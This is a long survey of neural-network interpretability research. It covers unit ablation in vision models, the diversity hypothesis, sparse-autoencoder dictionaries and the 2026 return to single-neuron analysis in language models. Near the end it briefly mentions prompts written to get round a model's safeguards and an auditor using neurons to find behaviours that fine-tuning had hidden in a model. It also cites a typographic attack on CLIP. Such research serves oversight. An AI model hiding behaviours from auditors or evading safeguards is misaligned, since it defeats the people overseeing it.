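An overlap score doesn't measure whether a detector affects the network's answer. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested this by setting units to zero in a VGG network trained on 365 kinds of scene. In the last convolutional layer, the four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

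| Units left in the layer | Ski resort or not (guessing: 50%) | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The other scenes followed the same pattern. On average, removing a scene's 20 most important units left accuracy at 53%, close to chance. Units important for many scenes also matched concepts better than units important for one scene or none.

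These numbers help explain an earlier disagreement. Some researchers had argued that units that respond selectively to one class contribute little or even do harm. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that such units are crucial for recognising particular classes. Average accuracy over hundreds of classes can hide their importance, as it does for the ski resorts.

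One unit in the scene network located aeroplanes, although no training label named them. The unit was also useful for another task, since a simple threshold on it separated ImageNet pictures of airliners and warplanes from those of other objects with 85.6% accuracy, counting both groups equally. The network had evidently learned to detect aeroplanes because they help identify scenes such as runways and hangars.

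Interpretable units can also arise without labels. Bau and colleagues found 19 units that matched objects and 41 that matched parts of objects in the fifth layer of a generative adversarial network trained on unlabelled pictures of kitchens. Such a network has to draw objects like ovens and chairs correctly to produce a convincing kitchen. In a similar network trained on churches, switching off 20 tree units removed more than half of the tree pixels, and the network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. The early self-supervised networks therefore did poorly because of their particular tasks rather than the lack of labels.

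### The diversity hypothesis

In 2020 Jacob Hilton and colleagues proposed that a network tends to form interpretable features at a given level of abstraction, such as edges or whole objects, if and only if its training data vary enough at that level. They called this the diversity hypothesis.

Hilton and colleagues proposed that interpretable features tend to arise if and only if the training data is diverse enough. Diversity is needed because a network that sees little variety can memorise its data instead of generalising, and memorised details rarely match a concept. The "if" direction is weaker, because a feature must also help with the task. Hilton and colleagues meant only that diversity is usually enough in practice.

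The idea came from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past saws, enemies and pits to reach a coin. The game generates each level at random from the same set of objects. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a network with five convolutional layers to play it. They found interpretable features mainly in the third layer, which located objects, and the arrangement of objects also varied between levels. The features in the lower and higher layers were hard to interpret, and the game has only a handful of visual patterns and a few simple rules.

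To test the hypothesis, they trained networks on seven different numbers of levels, with two networks for each number. They then reduced the third layer's activity to eight features per network. Two researchers, who weren't told the number of levels, scored each feature on whether it consistently picked out the same kind of object and whether its effect on the network's estimate of success made sense. The table shows averages of the published figures.

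| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Lowest and highest of four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4% and 53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6% and 23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10% and 21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24% and 45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54% and 90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75% and 90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70% and 96% |

The trend is large but poorly measured. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher gave a score of 53% and the other gave 9%. The researchers could also partly guess how many levels a network had trained on, because a network that had memorised its levels gave suspiciously smooth estimates of success. They stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which can exaggerate a trend. Hilton and colleagues called the hypothesis "highly unproven".

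A further test supports the interpretations of individual features in the well-trained network. When the researchers edited its weights to make it ignore the feature for saws, deaths by saw rose from 0.4% of levels to 12.8%, while other failures hardly changed. But the unedited network died on 32% of levels when they made the saws invisible to it, so it must have had other ways of detecting saws. An interpretable feature may so be only one of several places where a network computes a concept, as in the fractured networks that Kumar, Clune and colleagues described.

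Feature visualisation failed on CoinRun, producing only clouds of colour beyond the first layer. Drawing the game's objects in randomly generated styles did not help. The researchers suspect that the game can still be won using small configurations of pixels. If so, diversity helps only when the task forces the network to deal with it. Similarly, in the theory of transfer, extra source tasks help only if they involve new factors.

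### Networks trained to resist small changes

An adversarial example is a picture with changes too small for a person to notice that make a network give the wrong answer. To protect against them, researchers train the network on the worst small change δ to each picture:

minimise the average of max L(f(x + δ), y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

L is the usual loss, and ε sets how large the change may be. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues argued that training this way also improves the features. People ignore such tiny changes, so a network trained to ignore them too has to rely on patterns closer to the ones people see.

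"Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations" (2019) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a robust one, trained to resist adversarial perturbations. The experiment adjusted one picture until its features matched those of a second, very different picture. With the ordinary network, the adjusted picture still looked like the original, so two pictures that look unrelated to a person had nearly the same representation. With the robust network, the adjusted picture resembled the second one, even for kinds of object that were absent from training. Feature visualisation also produced recognisable patterns from the robust network without the usual regularisation.

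Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared adversarially robust networks with ordinary ones on 12 target datasets. Robust training lowers ImageNet accuracy considerably. At a high level of robustness, one design's ImageNet accuracy fell from 73.7% to 56.8%, but its accuracy after transfer to CIFAR-10 rose from 96.1% to 97.3%. With frozen features, the best robust networks scored higher on all 12 datasets, averaging 73.6% against 68.5% for ordinary networks, although some of the differences were within the noise. Without CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of tiny photographs, the average gap shrinks from 5.1 points to 2.7. After fine-tuning, the robust networks averaged 87.3% and the ordinary ones 86.6%.

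In these networks, a single change to training made features both easier to visualise and more useful on other datasets, but this does not show that readability caused the better transfer. The right amount of robustness also depended on the target dataset. Most needed an ε about a tenth as large as the CIFAR sets did, perhaps because a network trained to ignore larger changes also ignores fine details that distinguish similar classes.

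### Units that respond to photographs, drawings and words

CLIP, which learned from captions, has units that are more abstract than those of earlier classifiers. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes one that responds to photographs of spiders and of people dressed as Spider-Man, to comic-book drawings of the character, and to pictures of the word "spider". The paper also shows a unit in an older network that responds to photographed faces but hardly at all to drawn ones.

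Other units respond to regions of the world, emotions or styles of art. OpenAI says that most units in the version of CLIP it examined were "readily interpretable", which was its researchers' own judgement, based on feature visualisation and the inputs that activated each unit most strongly. Training on captions encourages a network to form such features, since "Spider-Man" can accompany a photograph, a drawing or a picture of a toy.

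Some units also exposed faults in CLIP. One unit for the Middle East was associated with terrorism. Another responded to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". By activating this unit with written dollar signs, the researchers made the model classify a dog as a piggy bank.

CLIP can often recognise that a photograph shows San Francisco, but the researchers found no unit for the city and no simple combination of units, such as "California" and "city", that represented it. They think the model stores this information as a direction across many units or in some more complicated form. A list of interpretable units can therefore leave out information the model stores.

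### Human tests of larger models

By 2023 there was reason to expect larger models to be easier to interpret, because a network with more units needs superposition less, and networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this on nine networks, from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million.

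The researchers chose about 84 units at random from each network. Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, and then had to say which of two new pictures activated it more. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed checks for attention and reliability.

When the examples were natural pictures, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did somewhat worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were not easier to interpret. Training on 400 million captioned pictures instead of about a million from ImageNet did not improve interpretability on average either, although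 it seemed to make later layers easier to interpret and earlier ones harder.

Synthesised images helped less than natural ones for every network tested with both. They helped significantly more for a robust ResNet-50 than for the ordinary version, which agrees with Engstrom and colleagues' findings.

The 80% came from an easy test, in which the two new pictures were among the most and least activating in all of ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated it on two networks with slightly less extreme pictures, taken from the 99th percentile of activation. Scores dropped sharply, and with synthesised examples they fell close to chance. Units that were easy to interpret in the first test were not necessarily easy in the second. Seeing what activates a unit most helped people much less in predicting its ordinary behaviour. Goh and colleagues had noticed something similar in CLIP, where a unit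 sometimes responds to different things at medium and strong activation.

Network Dissection had ranked ResNet well above GoogLeNet, but the two methods measure different things. A large network can have detectors for more concepts even if its average unit is no easier to understand.

The result for captioned pictures may not count against the diversity hypothesis, even though the larger collection was surely more varied. ImageNet may already be varied enough for its features to have reached a plateau, just as the CoinRun scores stopped rising at 30,000 levels. The study also covered only single units, so larger networks may still have readable features along other directions.

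### Dictionaries of features in DINOv2

Researchers have since looked for those directions with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) applied them to every layer of DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder. They recorded which ImageNet classes activated each feature and compared these with the categories of WordNet, which arranges words in a tree. A feature that was active for every kind of whale and nothing else would match "whale" perfectly.

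| Features examined | Number | Matching a category almost completely |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2's own units | 61,440 | 0 |
| Random directions | 491,520 | 6 |
| Dictionary features | 491,520 | 479 |

The dictionaries clearly had features that the units and random directions lacked, including ones for sharks and rays, woodwind instruments and warships. But 479 is only one feature in a thousand, and a feature active for a single class counts as a complete match. The measure probably also favours sparse features, because a unit that is slightly active for everything can't match a small category.

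Rewriting the features in this way reduced accuracy little, if at all, on most tests. A linear classifier for ImageNet scored 83.8% on the dictionary features and 83.2% on the originals. On pencil sketches, it scored 63.4% with the dictionary features and 62.2% with the originals. However, on paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of the same objects, its accuracy fell from 75.2% with the originals to 66.3% with the dictionary features. Olson and colleagues had trained the dictionaries on ImageNet photographs, so the dictionaries may have lacked entries for some of the features DINOv2 computes from art.

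Dictionaries of this kind can only contain directions. In *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small nonlinear network on CLIP's features, with separate units for each broad class. They report units for specific objects in the first layer, for groups such as chains, knots and padlocks in the second, and for backgrounds such as water in the third. Language models judged that a unit's description fitted about 83% of the pictures that activated it most strongly. The researchers had already selected these units because each one's top pictures resembled one another, so the figure is weak evidence about the rest.

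In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a dictionary of 32,000 features for DINOv2 and compared its entries with linear probes for three tasks to see which features each task relies on. Classification drew on features from across the dictionary. Segmentation relied on a compact group active along object outlines, and depth estimation relied on features for perspective, shadows and changes in texture. The groups often overlapped very little. This helps explain why one frozen encoder transfers to such different tasks, since it seems to hold separate and partly interpretable sets of features for them.

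For many ImageNet classes, Fel and colleagues found a pair of important features, one active on the object, such as a rabbit, and the other active everywhere except on the object, but only in pictures that contain it. In a transformer, information about the rabbit can reach every patch, so a feature can be active away from the object it represents. Network Dissection's overlap score would miss the second feature because its active area doesn't overlap the rabbit, and a person looking at a map of its activity might mistake it for a grass detector.

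## Interpreting the features of language models, 2022 to 2026

The dictionary methods that researchers applied to DINOv2 came from work on language models, whose individual units had proved hard to interpret. Each layer of a transformer includes a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with hidden units called neurons. At every token, a neuron computes one number, its activation, then multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the residual stream, a running total that later layers take as input.

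The sentiment unit of 2017 suggested that many neurons might be monosemantic, responding to one concept each. But most neurons in later models looked polysemantic, responding to several unrelated concepts. From 2022 the leading explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by representing them as overlapping directions. Many researchers therefore stopped trying to interpret single neurons and trained a second network to find the directions. In 2026 several groups returned to single neurons and reported that most of them are interpretable.

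*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemantic units don't by themselves show that a network uses superposition. In the earlier example, each rotated unit responds to both whiskers and grass, but there are only two features in two dimensions, and rotating back separates them. With three features in two dimensions, no choice of axes gives each feature its own unit.

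### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied small networks that compress a list of features x and then reconstruct it:

h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU, the rectified linear function, sets negative numbers to zero. Suppose there are three features, each either 0 or 1, and h has room for only two numbers. The network can give the features three directions at 120 degrees to one another:

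w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2), w₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The dot product of any two of these is −½, so each active feature subtracts ½ from the reading of the other two. This is called interference. With b = 0, the network reconstructs the features as follows:

| Active features | Stored as h | Before ReLU | After ReLU | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | (1, −½, −½) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
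| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | (½, ½, −1) | (½, ½, 0) | 0.5 |
| All three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 3 |

When only one feature is active, ReLU removes the interference completely. Errors occur only when features are active together. If each is active independently with probability p, the average error is

3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

The alternative is to store two features perfectly and always guess the average value, p, for the third, which gives an error of p(1 − p). If each feature is active 1% of the time, superposition has an error of 0.00015 and the alternative 0.0099, about 65 times as much. If each is active half the time, superposition is worse, at 0.56 against 0.25. The two errors are equal at p = ⅓. Sparsity favors superposition because two rare features are active together with a probability of only p², while leaving out a feature causes an error in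 proportion to p.

Elhage and colleagues found a similarly sudden switch in trained networks, which also arranged their features in triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes. They warned that it was very unclear how far this applied to real networks.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If an activation vector a is the sum of a few directions from a long list, one can try to recover the list from a large number of such vectors. The method descends from decades of work on sparse coding, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts. A sparse autoencoder computes

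c = ReLU(E(a − b) + e)

â = Dc + b

Each column of D is the direction of one dictionary entry, and the matching number in c is how strongly that entry is active. There are usually many more entries than numbers in a. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activation:

‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ cᵢ

The columns of D must have length 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could halve every number in c and double every column of D, which would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

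1. Run the language model on a large amount of text, without changing its weights, and record a at one layer for every token.
2. Compute c, â and the loss for a batch of these vectors.
3. Adjust E, D, b and e by gradient descent, then rescale the columns of D.
4. Repeat, restarting entries that have stopped activating.

Many later versions drop the penalty and simply keep the k largest numbers in c.

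The penalty affects which features appear. Suppose a model has perpendicular directions for "red" and "car", and both are active at strength 1. Using two dictionary entries would incur a penalty of 2λ, whereas using one "red car" entry that points along their sum would incur only √2λ, about 1.41λ. If red cars are common in the text, the dictionary may gain an entry for them even if the model always handles colour and object separately. An entry with a clear meaning can therefore be a product of the autoencoder's loss.

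To name an entry, a person or a language model reads the passages that activate it most and writes a description. The description is then scored on how well it predicts the entry's activation on new text. Researchers also intervene by setting entry i to a chosen value c′ᵢ, which changes the model's activations to

a + (c′ᵢ − cᵢ)dᵢ

where dᵢ is the entry's direction. If the entry stands for French, for example, a large c′ᵢ should make the model more likely to write in French.

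### The dictionaries of 2023 and 2024

In 2023 Anthropic split the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A rater scored neurons and features for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12.

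The following year Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of up to 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on each token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers set it to ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge. According to a summary in *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*, the entries responded to the same concept in several languages and in pictures, and those closest to the bridge entry concerned San Francisco and California.

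The autoencoders' main weakness was that they reconstructed the model's activations poorly. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the activations at a single layer with the autoencoder's output usually made next-token predictions about as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Papers had made the damage look small by reporting it as a difference in loss. An increase from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements in a model's loss take the most computation.

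Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's work on sparse autoencoders, basically agreed with Bushnaq, but also wanted to measure whether one can explain exactly when each entry activates. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that researchers did not know how to judge the quality of an autoencoder, but guessed that the method could still be useful.

### The tests of 2025

A dictionary can be used to detect a concept, such as whether a text is harmful. So can a linear probe trained on labelled examples. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two on 113 datasets, including cases with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, where ready-made concepts might be expected to help most. Dictionary features sometimes did better on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues found that writing an instruction in the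 prompt was the best way to steer a model's output, and that sparse autoencoders were uncompetitive at this too.

Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, with different random starting weights. When each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. Older autoencoders, which penalize total activation, were more consistent across runs than those that keep only the k largest feature activations. The features from one run therefore can't be a complete list of the features in a model. Paulo and Belrose recommended treating them as one useful way of dividing up the model's activations.

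Other researchers trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights. The automatic interpretability scores were similar to those for trained models, although a random network has learned nothing. One explanation is that the text itself has sparse structure, which random layers largely preserve. The word "bridge" starts out as the same vector every time it occurs, so an autoencoder can find a feature for it even in an untrained model. Another explanation is that random layers create or amplify such structure. Some features of trained models clearly came from learned computation, but the usual average scores could not distinguish them from the rest. Belinkov had found that studies of probes lacked the same baseline, a comparison with untrained networks.

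By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards solving specific safety problems, measuring progress by experiment (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

Researchers who kept using dictionaries mostly replied that the tests had measured the wrong use. Kenny Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that sparse autoencoders are suited to discovering concepts nobody has thought of, rather than acting on known ones. A probe can't discover such concepts, since somebody has to choose its labels first, so this is a fairly good reply to the comparison with probes. Differences between runs also matter less under this view, because a surprising and correct discovery is useful even if another run would have missed it. But the reply doesn't address the random networks, where a clear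 description of a feature didn't show that the network had learned anything, so each discovery still has to be tested separately by intervention.

Researchers have also used variants of the autoencoder to trace how one feature leads to another. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace a step of the computation instead of only describing the result. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) replaces both the attention and the MLP blocks of GPT-2 with several of these variants. Typically only 10 to 20 features are active per token in the parts that determine where attention goes.

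### Whether a network has to consist of features

Lewis Smith, a member of the same Google DeepMind team, questioned an assumption behind the whole approach in a 2024 essay, *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*. The strong feature hypothesis is that a network's activations consist entirely of features, directions that stand for concepts, so a complete list of them would explain the computation. This is a much stronger claim than that some directions stand for concepts.

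The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives the example of a programmer who says that a rival's chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. The description is accurate and predicts the program's moves, but no line of the code contains such a rule. The habit results from many other rules for choosing moves. A neural network could have a similar disposition without any direction that represents it, and then no dictionary of features, however large, would include it.

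Readable dictionary entries are weak evidence against Smith's argument, because an autoencoder returns entries whatever it is trained on, and produced describable ones even from random networks. Better evidence would be a set of named features that could replace the activations with hardly any loss. The dictionaries Bushnaq criticised were far from achieving this, though their errors could equally come from features that a better autoencoder would find.

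### The return to single neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested how few neurons account for subject-verb agreement. For example, after "The secretaries near the cars", a model should prefer "have" to "has". They measured the difference between the model's scores for the two verbs and ranked the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B by their estimated effect on it. They then fixed all but the top-ranked neurons at their average activation.

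The main measure, faithfulness, is the share of the original difference that remains when every neuron outside the chosen set is fixed at its average. If the difference is 4 in the full model and 0 with every neuron at its average, a set that produces 3.8 is 95% faithful. The second measure is whether the difference disappears when only the chosen neurons are fixed at their averages. Of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons, about 100 were enough to control the verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both measures. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than neurons.

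Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders, and Arora and colleagues attributed this to two choices of method. The first was to treat the coordinates of the MLP's output as its neurons. Each coordinate is a weighted sum of thousands of neurons, and nothing in the design favours one set of axes for the output over another. The activations inside the block pass through a nonlinear function one by one, which ties the computation to their axes, as it probably did in Network Dissection's rotation test. Using these activations instead gave sets of neurons about a hundred times smaller. The second choice was how to estimate each neuron's effect, for which Arora and colleagues used a more accurate method.

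Choosing between two verb forms is an easy task, and a small set of neurons can still be hard to interpret. In a second experiment, however, the model had to identify a city's state and then name that state's capital. Small groups of neurons handled specific steps, such as finding the state, and changing their activations changed the answer.

#### Ninety per cent with one main job

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, went further. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped make the original case for superposition. The essay estimates, from preliminary checks of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

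A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In most recent language models, a neuron multiplies two numbers computed from the residual stream r:

activation = SiLU(gᵀr) × (uᵀr)

SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU, so the first factor, called the gate, is close to zero unless gᵀr is positive. The second factor can have either sign. A neuron with output vector w therefore adds a positive multiple of w in some contexts and a negative multiple in others, and these can have unrelated meanings. Counting each sign separately makes neurons look more interpretable, but the way the network computes gives a reason to do so.

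The essay attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what Cammarata calls recursive generalisation. One neuron first learned to detect the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step was a natural extension of the last, but the inputs look unrelated to someone who sees only the final neuron.

Cammarata also rejects the old evidence for superposition in image networks. In the best-known example, a car feature seemed to be spread over several dog units, but no later unit used that combination. Almost none of the units in the last layer of InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier, had been easy to interpret. In a version with the same size and training data, but with design changes that help deep layers learn, Cammarata judged 99% to 100% of the last-layer units interpretable. Zimmermann and colleagues had tested the original network, also called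 GoogLeNet, more strictly by asking people to predict which pictures would activate a unit.

The 90% figure is rough, as stated in the essay, because it depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one thing or several.

#### Judging neurons by what they contribute

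A neuron that activates in unrelated contexts may still have the same effect in all of them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which reports research at Anthropic, gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B. One neuron is active in a passage about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both it makes the word "John" more likely. An earlier automatic description, based only on when the neuron was active, did not mention John.

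Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to interpret what a neuron contributes. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed this technique in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to show which concepts a model is ready to put into words. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

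The 1% figure covers only neurons that contribute two concepts at the same moment. It excludes a neuron that contributes one concept in one context and an unrelated concept in another, although many people would call it polysemantic.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also judge neurons by their role in the computation. They study Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many MLP blocks. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the others. Research agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and a second model using these descriptions was 95% accurate at telling passages that activated a neuron from random text.

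That comparison is easy because it uses random text. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This undid 73% of the recoverable damage. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

#### Objections from larger models and stranger text

Tigges and colleagues also set the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero on each token, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. As Bushnaq pointed out for autoencoders, a small percentage increase in loss can correspond to a large reduction in training. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla scaling law predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it is trained on. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of text, halving both would cut the training computation to a quarter and raise the predicted loss by about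 2.9%. The comparison is rough because the models and test text are different, but a 2.9% increase isn't negligible.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose in all four families of ordinary, single-block models, though only 1.4-fold in one of them. The model that Tigges and colleagues tested also has an expert that every token passes through, which they left intact. Counting it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons.

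Accounting for everything the largest Gemma model does at one token would therefore require reading 286,000 activations, even if each had a perfect description. Arora and colleagues needed so few because they were explaining one choice between two verbs.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different objection: the results depend on which texts the researchers tried. Descriptions that work on ordinary text might fail on gibberish, on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, or on prompts written to get round its safeguards. Safety researchers care most about unusual cases like these.

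#### Superposition in the residual stream

Neurons can be readable even if other parts of the network use superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. One reason is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Another is that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 459,000 neurons add their output to a stream of 4,096 dimensions, or 112 neurons per dimension, so their output vectors can't all be perpendicular.

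The toy model of 2022 fits this view quite well. Its two-dimensional h only stores features, and the nonlinear step comes afterwards, so h is more like the residual stream than a layer of neurons. On this view, sparse autoencoders are still a reasonable tool for the residual stream, where Anthropic applied them in Claude 3 Sonnet.

### What changed between 2022 and 2026

Estimates of how many neurons are interpretable have varied widely. A summary of a 2022 Anthropic paper, *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, describes a test of whether a neuron was interpretable at first glance. People quickly found a hypothesis for 35% of ordinary neurons. A new activation function raised this to 60%, though its developers suspected that it had merely moved some superposition into the smaller activations. Cammarata recalls two much lower figures from 2023, one from a project at OpenAI.

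| Year | Model | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Anthropic's own models | whether a person quickly finds a hypothesis | 35% of ordinary neurons |
| 2023 | Anthropic's one-layer model | a rater's score from 0 to 14 | median of 0 |
| 2023 | OpenAI's GPT-2 | automatic descriptions, by the most generous measure | 1.7% of neurons |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | one main job for each sign, with related offshoots allowed | about 90% of poles |
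| 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B | two unrelated concepts contributed at once | about 1% of sampled cases or fewer |

Much of this variation comes from differences in how it was measured. The first three results range from almost none to a third, even though they came within about a year and a half of one another and from broadly similar models. The tools also improved. The automatic descriptions of 2023 came from a model that read a few passages, while in 2026 research agents could run experiments on a neuron. Arora and colleagues closed the gap between neurons and autoencoders by changing only their method, on a model that was already more than a year old.

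The definition of "interpretable" changed too. In 2023 a neuron counted as interpretable only if one description covered everything that activated it. By 2026 researchers were treating positive and negative activations separately, giving more weight to strong activations, and asking what a neuron contributes or how its uses are connected. The neuron for "iy" and "do it yourself" might well have failed the 2023 test, but Cammarata counts it as a success. These choices are defensible because strong activations matter most to the output, but they mean the new figures can't be compared with the old ones.

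The strongest evidence that the models themselves became easier to interpret comes from image models, where Cammarata changed InceptionV1's design but kept its size and training data. Applying the methods of 2026 to GPT-2 would test this directly for language models. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to check the 90% figure.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) gave single neurons the practical test that dictionary features had done poorly on. They used neurons to detect harmful text, choosing them by what activates them and what they contribute. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find behaviours that fine-tuning had hidden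 in a model.
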